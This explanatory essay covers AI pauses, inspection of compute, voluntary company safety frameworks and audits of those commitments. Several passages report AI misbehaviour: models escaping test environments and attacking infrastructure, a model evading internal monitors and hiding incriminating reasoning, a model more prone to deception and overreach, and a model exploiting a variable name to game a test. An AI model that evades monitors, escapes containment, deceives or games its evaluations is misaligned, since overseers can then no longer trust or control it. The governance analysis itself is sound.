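Inspectors inside a declared data centre have to tell whether chips are running an old model or training a new one. The draft would give them permanent access, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power use and network traffic. They could also rerun a sample of a company's declared work and compare the results. If they still could not tell, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

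Chips could eventually do some of this checking. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose hardware that caps the amount of training or works only with a valid licence. Scher and colleagues expect it to take two to five years to develop versions that could withstand a hostile government, so a pause that began sooner would depend on inspectors on site.

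Under the draft, each country could request an inspection of a suspected secret site, and the host would have to open it within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the coalition's executive council, whose first two members are the United States and China, would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so either country could veto an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a country no right to refuse such an inspection, although no member has ever requested one. Without a similar rule, the United States and China would have to rely on their intelligence services and on whistleblowers, to whom the draft offers asylum.

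### What would stay hidden

Existing chips outside declared buildings are the weakest point in enforcement. Epoch AI has traced the ownership of 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Much of the rest is probably traceable too, but Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million chips might remain unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't establish where it is. Epoch AI had located the buildings for only 15 percent of the chips, though it looked only for very large buildings.

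Satellites can reliably find a data centre with the computing power of about 10,000 H100s or more. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws around 10 megawatts and needs far more cooling equipment than an ordinary building of its size. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hotel or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. These limits come from a single open study. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the study considered buildings that nobody was trying to disguise. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s.

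A site with 10,000 H100s would be near the limit of what satellites can find. At the speeds that Scher and colleagues assume, it could complete a banned training run of 10^24 operations in little more than a day, and one of 10^26, the size that the FRONTIER Act covers, in about four months. Four months is shorter than the 6.89-month response window in Gan's example, although one large run would not by itself make a country the leader.

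The machine-learning researcher Krueger (2026) is more optimistic in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*. He founded a nonprofit that warns about AI and supports an indefinite global moratorium. He and 26 colleagues propose that factories stop making chips that can train AI and switch to ones that can only run approved models. Growth in the stock of chips would then no longer help a cheat, which would remove the cause of Gan's shrinking window. Krueger's team estimates that governments could locate and control more than 99.9 percent of existing chips. But 0.1 percent of 20.2 million is about 20,000, enough for two sites of 10,000.

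Research is even easier to hide. The computation needed to reach a given capability has been falling by a factor of three each year, so after two more years of research, a hidden cluster could do what now takes a cluster nine times its size. The MIRI draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on such research, including resident auditors, interviews with researchers, AI systems that review a company's code, and sting operations. The United States has stationed inspectors permanently at nuclear power plants since 1978. Its financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the resulting fines, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so governments could keep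 track of many of them.

These checks would work better on a company than on a small group. About half of the algorithmic advances used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from experiments that needed less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret group would eventually need more chips and become easier to notice. Scher guesses informally that criminalizing the research would cut the effort put into it to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level.

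Checks on people, such as interviews with scientists, would be less effective if AI systems did research themselves, because someone could copy those systems onto hidden computers. Scher adds that monitoring AI systems closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people, but inspectors can monitor only the systems they know about.

### Three earlier moratoria

Scientists and governments have paused dangerous work before.

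| Moratorium | Whom it covered | How long it lasted | Why it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Biologists everywhere, voluntarily | About seven months | Scientists agreed on safety rules |
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, through parallel promises | Almost three years | The Soviet Union resumed testing |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014–17 | Work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses that sought new US government funding | About three years | The government adopted a review process |

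The recombinant DNA moratorium began when prominent biologists published a letter asking colleagues to put off certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. At the Asilomar conference in California in February 1975, scientists agreed to match the strictness of laboratory containment to the danger of each experiment, while the most dangerous experiments stayed off limits. The moratorium was short because physical containment gave biologists a practical measure to agree on. AI developers have no containment as dependable, as the escapes from OpenAI's test environments in 2026 showed. The biologists also had little money at stake and were not trying to overtake a rival state.

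The moratorium on nuclear tests is a closer match for an agreement between the United States and China. It had no treaty and no inspectors. France, which had made no commitment, tested its first bomb in 1960. The Soviet Union prepared in secret while diplomats were still negotiating a permanent ban, and on 1 September 1961 it began a long series of tests, including the largest explosion ever made. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but was not ready to start a new series in the atmosphere until the following April. The moratorium had stopped explosions without limiting preparations for them. A pause on AI that let both sides accumulate chips would similarly make it easier to restart suddenly.

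The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but left out underground tests because they were hard to detect. The nuclear powers went on testing underground for decades. An AI treaty could similarly cover only the largest data centres, which would make it easier to enforce but allow small experiments to continue. This exemption would be more harmful for AI because small experiments can reduce the computing power needed to violate the treaty later.

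The pause on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous or contagious, shows the limits of enforcing a pause through public funding. The pause stopped 21 projects, and officials later exempted 10 of them. The government only asked privately funded laboratories to join, and it had no authority over foreign ones. Frontier AI companies get their money from investors and customers, so withholding public grants would barely affect them.

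### Support for a pause in late 2026

Americans are more willing to slow AI down than to stop it. In an October poll, 64 percent of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast". CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few of the 2,051 adults surveyed in September wanted to stop AI completely, and that most thought the United States must develop it faster than China. The United States could slow AI down and keep a lead over China much more easily if China slowed down too.

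Krueger writes that most Americans, including 70 percent of Democrats, would support American companies pausing alone until Congress acts. This may not conflict with the CBS survey, because a pause until Congress acts sounds more temporary than stopping AI completely. He also reads the November elections as a vote for a pause, noting that 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centres went against the industry. That is weaker evidence, since many people oppose data centres because of electricity bills or local disruption.

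Some members of the new Congress want to restrict advanced AI. Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for Democrats to put a pause on advanced AI and Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence at the top of their agenda on the first day. But President Trump opposes slowing down because he thinks China would gain an advantage. He could veto a pause, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him. The president has more freedom in foreign policy, where an international agreement would have to begin.

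Trump said he had discussed possible cooperation with China on AI safety during a visit to Beijing earlier in 2026, according to Channels TV. But neither the current US-China safety talks nor the governance body that China launched in July is close to letting foreign inspectors count chips. Judging by Gan's model, the two governments would also value an agreement differently. If the leader expected to win 60 percent of control in a race instead of half, the follower would gain less from cooperating, and the agreement could last only until month 2.9.

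The companies' offers to pause depend on each other. According to the British peer Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis said at the World Economic Forum in January that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed. Anthropic said in June that the world should have the option of a pause, but that several major companies in several countries would have to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could verify. It thinks this would be harder than nuclear arms control because AI training is much easier to hide than a missile silo. Some White House officials and industry rivals accused Anthropic of using safety as a pretext for slowing its competitors.

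A company gives up little by making a conditional offer while nobody can meet the condition. The offer could still matter if governments developed the means to verify that companies had paused, because each company would then have to accept inspection or explain its refusal. Anthropic said it would bring officials, scientists and competing companies together to work out how verification might work.

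## How voluntary company frameworks work

No major government has adopted a pause, but several AI companies have written their own rules about when to stop. Twelve had published safety frameworks by 2025, according to Stelling, Murray and colleagues' *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). In most of them, the company names the severe risks, decides how capable a model would have to be to create each one, tests its models for that capability, and chooses safeguards to match. It also states who decides what happens if a safeguard is missing.

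### From a severe risk to a safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks a capability if it could plausibly lead to such harm, if the company can measure it, and if people could not have done the same damage with the tools of 2021. The damage must also be immediate or impossible to prevent once it is under way. The three areas that qualify are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI.

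OpenAI tracks only the dangers it can measure, so it leaves out some of those closest to a loss of control. A model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown is on a separate list for further research, which has no thresholds, as is its ability to undermine its own safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found that for loss of control, companies typically describe open research directions instead of the safeguards they would need to describe.

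Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, has four thresholds. Two cover models that help people make chemical or biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for new ones. The third covers models with enough access and independence to sabotage the institutions that rely on them, and the fourth covers models that automate research. None is specifically for cyberattacks.

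Some thresholds are hard to define. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold also applies if automation plausibly doubles the rate of AI progress. If a normal year of progress is worth a ninefold increase in training compute, a year at double the rate would be worth two such increases, or 81-fold. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the doubling must be in overall progress. If AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it enough to keep progress steady, the company would not count the threshold as crossed on that ground.

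OpenAI has two levels for each capability. A model at the "High" level makes an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI needs safeguards even while developing it.

To determine a model's capability level, OpenAI runs automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. It tests versions that rarely refuse, since refusals can hide what a model can do. In one biology test, the model must find what went wrong in virology experiments. OpenAI set the score for that test at 31 percent, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile achieves. GPT-6 Astra scored 56 percent, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). When OpenAI counted refusals as successes, Astra passed the preset score on three of the four tests for High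 biological capability, so the company treats it as High.

OpenAI had no such obvious comparison with experts for the Critical level in biology. It set provisional thresholds on three new tests, partly by surveying 14 outside specialists, and Astra fell short of all the thresholds. Tests can also leak their answers. In an older protein test, some unfinished versions of a model used a variable's name to work out how many candidates were correct, which is partly why OpenAI is retiring the test.

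OpenAI's safeguards depend on whether the danger comes from a malicious user or from the model itself. If the danger is a user, OpenAI can train the model to refuse, monitor its use, or restrict access. It can limit a misaligned model's permissions and watch what the model does. Under rules OpenAI introduced in summer 2026, its monitoring system pages staff when it finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

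At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and safeguards and recommends what to do. The company's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide.

### How OpenAI applied its Critical threshold to Astra

OpenAI was still using version 2 of its framework, from April 2025, when it released Astra in September 2026. Under that version, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, with no human help, it can produce working "zero-day exploits of all severity levels" against many well-protected critical systems. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. Version 2 specified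 no safeguards for this level and instead required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified them.

On 6 August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

On 1 September OpenAI gave Astra its first Critical rating, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains. Further tests supported the rating. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two unreported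 flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also escaped from a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

In the same announcement, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, compared with 59 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set traps modelled on the Hugging Face incident to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing its task. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of tests, and Astra in none. OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first, and released the model on 3 September, four weeks after first suspecting it might be Critical.

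Some of the evidence was less reassuring. The system card reports that Astra puts less incriminating information into its written reasoning than Sol did, and that it can sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers instruct it to. OpenAI was relying on those monitors as a second line of defence against misbehaviour.

The case also shows that the effect of a commitment depends on its wording. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks and some for longer, but continued other work on Astra throughout. The framework does not define "further development", so it is unclear whether OpenAI had halted it. OpenAI could also end the halt by specifying the missing safeguards itself. In Version 2, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but Astra reached that level before the update. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)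 reported on 18 August that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework. The company was therefore deciding what counted as adequate safety while it had a finished model waiting for approval.

### The clauses that decide a framework's strength

Two companies can run similar tests and still make very different promises about what they will do with the results.

| Question | OpenAI, version 2 | Anthropic, version 3.4 |
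|---|---|---|
| Do missing safeguards stop training or only release? | Mainly release at the High level, but development too at the Critical level | Both, but only if Anthropic has a clear lead or all its close rivals can show strong safety measures |
| May the company relax its rules if a rival does not follow them? | Yes, if the overall risk does not meaningfully rise, OpenAI admits the change, and its safeguards stay stronger than the rival's | Its strictest standards are recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to meet alone |
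| Who decides in a particular case? | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and sometimes the board and a trust |
| Who can change the text? | OpenAI | Anthropic's board, after consulting the trust |

Anthropic needs approval from both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust when a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' systems would pose the danger anyway. The trust is an independent body that helps choose the board.

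On paper, OpenAI's promise to stop is firmer, because it applies whether or not the company is in the lead. Its clause about rivals weakens that promise, but OpenAI must still remain more protective than the rival. Two companies with this clause therefore could not weaken each other's safeguards step by step, but a third company without it could lead both to weaken theirs. If the third company's safeguards stopped half of all attacks, OpenAI could in principle relax its own from stopping 90 percent to just over 50 percent, as long as it judged that the overall risk would not meaningfully rise.

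It is also unclear how good a safeguard has to be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of version 2, supports the framework's structure but criticizes it for mostly not specifying a level of assurance, and so concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment". For example, version 2 doesn't establish whether Astra's refusal rate of 91.5 percent is enough. If every attempt to get around the model's training had an independent 8.5 percent chance of working, someone who tried ten times would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915^10). OpenAI has further safeguards behind the refusals, but the framework doesn't set a required rate for those either.

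Stelling and colleagues found the same vagueness across the industry. They scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, mostly adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. The median score was 18 percent, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. The scores predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its framework. They also measure only what companies put in writing, so a careful company with a short document would score badly.

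Companies can also use their discretion to be more cautious than their frameworks require. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it did poorly on alignment tests. The model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits OpenAI for the cancellation but argues that a private company should not make that decision. Since then, OpenAI has required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says only that the results "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, and it gives nobody outside the company a vote.

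### How promises to pause have changed

Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. By July 2026 it had issued nine versions of the policy, five of them in 2026.

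The 2024 revision kept the promise to pause but loosened the testing around it. Anthropic replaced some fixed testing requirements with a general argument that a model was far enough from a threshold. It also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six. In its log of revisions, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round three days late, and argues that longer intervals avoid rushed work. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security standard had to withstand. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the weapons risk it had in mind came mainly from many users getting past the safeguards.

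The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the policy and gave up the unconditional promise. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one company paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

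The reasoning resembles the case against one country pausing alone, and it has the same weakness. If every company goes ahead because it is sure its rivals will, none of them stops. The original promise was also meant for the time when it would be hard to keep. But governments could mistakenly rely on a promise that a company would abandon under pressure, so it is better that Anthropic withdrew it openly beforehand.

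In exchange, Anthropic must now publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and say so when it considers a risk high in absolute terms. It also publishes safety goals, which it does not treat as firm commitments, and grades its own progress on them. The new policy therefore gives the public more information about the danger but a weaker assurance that Anthropic will stop.

In April 2026, after readers asked for clarification, Anthropic added that it could still pause whenever it thought it should, which any company can do without a policy. In July, it revised the policy to require that at least 200 staff see the complete risk reports, rather than all employees with regular clearance. Anthropic wanted to protect sensitive details as it grew, but the change leaves fewer people able to notice a misleading omission.

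OpenAI has changed its rules less often. In 2025 it stopped tracking persuasion risks, such as the use of AI to sway voters, under its framework because they did not meet the criteria for severe harm. It moved them to its other policies instead. When OpenAI announced the latest rewrite in August 2026, it said it needed a broader approach that covered training as well as deployment.

### The race to the top

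A company may benefit from binding itself to safety commitments. Amodei says Anthropic aims to show that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, so that companies compete on safety. He calls this a "race to the top". A good safety record should help a company attract customers, as well as researchers who care about safety. Its rivals then have to copy its practices or lose customers and researchers to it.

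Companies have copied each other to some extent. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) appeared three months after Anthropic's first policy. In version 2, OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that a Meta framework informed its choice of risks to track. According to GovAI, company frameworks also served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Once one company adopts a measure, its rivals find it harder to tell legislators that the measure is impractical.

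The scores from Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies are slow to adopt each other's best practices, though. A company that matched the best competitor on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. The gap is largest in governance, where that company would score 75 percent and the median is 20 percent, even though appointing a risk officer or setting up an internal audit requires no scientific breakthrough. Anthropic had described a senior risk officer's job in detail, but the median company scored zero on having one. If companies readily copied each other, these relatively easy measures should have spread first.

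Delaying a model can lose a company its lead, a far greater sacrifice than creating a new job title. A better reputation is unlikely to make up for that loss when rivals are only a few months behind. Accordingly, if a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic's policy promises a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay a model in the meantime.

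### Promises that depend on rivals

A company can reduce the disadvantage of acting alone by making its promises conditional on where competitors stand. Anthropic makes two such promises that could stop development, and both apply only to models that cross its threshold for automated research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can make the same argument about its own risk, Anthropic will delay until its protections are at least as good as theirs.

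These two cases do not cover a likely third, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless or secretive. Anthropic might still pause in that case, but it has not promised to. If a decision to go ahead relied heavily on what other companies were doing, its board and the trust would have to approve it.

Secrecy alone can prevent a conditional promise from taking effect. Suppose Anthropic has four close rivals, all of them careful, and each has an independent 50 percent chance of being able to prove it. The chance that Anthropic would have evidence about all four is 0.5^4, or about 6 percent. If each rival had a 95 percent chance of being able to prove it, that figure would rise to 0.95^4, or about 81 percent.

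Two companies that can see what the other is doing may still both race. If each has promised to hold back only if the other does, racing breaks neither promise. To avoid this, one company has to hold back first, or they have to agree on a date to start. Amodei warns that some coordination between companies is legally difficult and would need government support, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree to.

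Embedded evaluators are supposed to provide the missing evidence. Under Amodei's proposal, every frontier company would give a team from an outside organisation, such as METR, lasting access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. A rival could then learn, without seeing the company's code or research plans, that the company had kept a promise.

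This would go well beyond the outside reviews that Anthropic's policy already requires. An external reviewer receives an almost complete copy of a risk report and has 30 days to comment publicly. The policy requires a review only if the trust requests one, or if the report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version omits important information. A reviewer can criticise the reasoning in a report but may never learn about an event that its writers left out, which an embedded evaluator might see happen.

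Amodei committed Anthropic to this step in September 2026 without waiting for anyone else, and called on governments to require it of the other frontier companies. Acting alone makes Anthropic's conduct more visible to its rivals, which helps them make and keep conditional promises, but it doesn't show Anthropic what its rivals are doing, so Anthropic's own conditions are as hard to meet as before.

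Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks. But bank supervisors have legal powers, and a bank cannot simply ask them to leave. Unless a law protects them, evaluators depend on the company for access, and perhaps for their next contract. Anthropic's rules for external reviewers partly address this dependence. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company, the trust must approve their selection, and they may publish criticism if they leave out confidential details. The policy does not apply these rules to embedded evaluators.

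### Commitments that governments broker

Governments have tried to solve the same problem by getting companies to make commitments at the same time. In July 2023, the White House announced commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The companies agreed to test models before release, partly with outside experts, to share information about risks, and to protect model weights against theft. They did not set any thresholds or promise to stop.

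At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each agreed to publish a framework and set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Unlike Anthropic's policy since February 2026, this promise did not depend on what rivals did. But each company set its own thresholds, so it could keep the promise by setting them high, and the text contained no penalties.

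Some laws now give these frameworks limited force. In California, a large developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fine is trivial for a company like Anthropic, but it still gives companies a reason to promise less or use vaguer words. Companies can also keep their legal and voluntary promises in separate documents. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for Californian and European requirements, which applies only the relevant parts of the company's approach. OpenAI said its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic likewise addresses legal definitions of catastrophic risk in separate compliance documents.

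The executive order of June 2026 asked companies to voluntarily give the US government access to their most capable models before release. Under an ordinary licensing law, by contrast, a company may not sell its product without permission, but it can read the conditions and usually appeal a refusal.

Lee nevertheless calls the result a de facto licensing system, because within weeks the government had restricted models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. A company planning a release now has to expect that it could lose the right to sell a model if it refuses to cooperate, so in practice it needs the government's agreement, even though no statute requires it.

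Pressure of this kind can keep a careful company from losing ground by waiting, which company frameworks cannot do, but only if officials treat all developers alike. The administration has not published the conditions, so a company can't know in advance which safeguards would satisfy it, and rivals can't tell whether officials are applying the same standard to everyone. The order also covers only models that are ready for release, so companies still make decisions about training and internal use under their own frameworks.

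## Whether companies keep their commitments, and what follows for others

Companies write their own frameworks, so outsiders have to find out how much each company has promised and whether it has kept those promises. One audit from 2025 looked for evidence of what companies had done, and another examined the text of their promises.

### Evidence that companies did what they promised

By July 2024, 16 companies had signed the eight commitments that the White House first announced in 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it met the item. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every item. They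 agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores, compared with about half if both had guessed at random. The whole team then settled the disagreements.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, each scored at least 66 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7 percent.

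Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. They did best on labelling AI-generated sound and images, with 92 percent, but that figure is inflated because half of the companies made no such models and received full marks anyway.

A company may score zero on a commitment it kept, because the companies had agreed to publish information about only some of their work and may have good reasons to keep their security arrangements secret. Scoring a point doesn't prove that the commitment changed what a company did. All 16 companies described what their models can do, which they would probably have done anyway to sell them. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for those that signed two months later, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted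 the commitments better. They want companies to report what they did to meet each commitment, so that outsiders can tell which actions resulted from it.

### How much the frameworks promise

In the other audit, Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the twelve company frameworks. Scores ranged from 34 percent for Anthropic to 8 percent for Cohere, with a median of 18 percent. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, and almost none of the twelve described a way to look for dangers that nobody had yet identified. SaferAI had a conflict of interest because it had helped G42, an Abu Dhabi company, write the framework that came third, but it disclosed this and published its reasons for every score.

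Eight companies appear in both audits.

| Company | Public evidence of meeting the White House commitments | Content of its safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

The two columns use different scales, so the gap between them means little. A company can get full marks for conduct by doing the modest things the White House asked for. SaferAI judged the frameworks by the standards of much older industries, so their low scores are unsurprising.

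Neither column measures how much risk a company has avoided. In the White House audit, a company earned a point for publishing that it restricts access to model weights, but nobody tested whether a thief could steal them. SaferAI checked whether a framework sets thresholds, and a company could score well with thresholds too high to catch a dangerous model in time. OpenAI's 83 percent does not conflict with the attack on Hugging Face, because none of the 30 items concerned keeping agents inside a test environment.

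Some promises were specific enough for outsiders to see that companies had broken them. Six companies that had promised to publish a framework after the Seoul summit, including France's Mistral, had not done so by the time of SaferAI's audit. Elon Musk's xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on them. xAI's draft framework had also set numerical capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyber in July 2025, and the final framework, published the next month, no longer included them.

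### Ratings and revisions in 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most recent broad rating. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with a C+, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, both with a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The panel gave no company more than a D+ on existential safety, which covers preparation for AI that could escape human control.

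The panel reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement. The institute has campaigned for a pause since 2023, and one panellist, Krueger, supports a global moratorium, so the grades partly reflect their views on how much safety is enough. But anyone can check the retreat from pause promises by comparing versions of the companies' frameworks.

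In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve framework revisions by seven companies. Of 306 significant changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 percent) weakened or removed the commitment or moved it to another document. The companies also added 173 new commitments, a third of them in Meta's 2026 revision, so a framework can grow longer while many of its older commitments become weaker.

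Companies often did not explain these changes in their announcements and change logs. Of 392 changes in revisions that came with an announcement or change log, companies left 30 percent unmentioned. For another 34 percent, they named the general subject but did not explain what had changed. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one threshold partly by a doubling of the rate of AI progress between 2020 and 2024. It replaced this with a vaguer comparison to "historical rates" and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

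Companies did not clearly identify 70 percent of the changes that weakened their commitments, compared with 52 percent of those that strengthened them. Zhu does not infer that they meant to hide anything, since the staff who write a change log may be proudest of what they added. Publishing a copy with every edit marked solves the problem, and Anthropic does this for most revisions. It did not do so for its largest revision, the February 2026 rewrite, and it did not clearly identify 58 of that rewrite's 86 significant changes.

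Zhu counts dropping a minor detail and dropping a promise to pause as one change each. Anthropic's Claude models did most of the initial classification, and no second person checked it independently. Results were consistent across repeated runs on whether a commitment had become weaker, but less so on whether the company had disclosed the change. The 75 percent figure is therefore more reliable than the disclosure figures.

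### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

AI companies' promises are too recent for anyone to know whether they prevent disasters. The chemical industry has a longer record of such promises. In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. The US industry's trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of codes containing more than 100 management practices. All members had to adopt the codes, but each set its own targets and assessed its own progress. By the late 1990s, the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

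In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox examined 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They compared each plant's emissions, weighted by toxicity, with the level expected for its size and type of production. Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members of the industry's self-regulation program, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for lasting differences between companies, so the safest conclusion is that members improved no faster.

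If companies joined because they found pollution hard to reduce, that could hide a benefit of joining. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this by using pressures on a company's other plants. For example, if local politics force a company to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining costs the company less, but the cleanup doesn't directly reduce pollution at its plant in Louisiana. They still found no reduction in pollution among members, and in some estimates members' toxic air pollution was 7 to 9 percent higher than that of comparable plants.

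The same programme seems to have prevented accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a 69 percent reduction. A different method gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents, or roughly 15 percent of the same accident rate. A likely reason for the contrast with pollution is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, whereas pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, voluntary AI frameworks should work better against failures that cost the developer money than against those that mainly harm outsiders.

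From 2005 the programme required members to obtain third-party certification, but outside inspection alone did not fix it. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* followed 821 plants and found no detectable average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no statistically significant effect on accidents either, although accidents are rare enough that their data could miss a modest effect. These results are discouraging for President Trump's September accord with technology companies, because the accord relies on outside auditors but has no penalties.

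### Mutual inspection in nuclear power

US nuclear operators set up a stricter system after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Their Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect each site. As of 2011, it inspected 104 reactors every two years, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*.

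INPO gives each plant a numerical grade and keeps its reports confidential, according to slides by Ellis, its former head. A poor grade can raise a plant's insurance premiums, and pressure from INPO can lead to a shutdown or a change of management, according to slides published by CSIS. Some operators resisted during the first five years, and the industry responded by giving INPO more authority.

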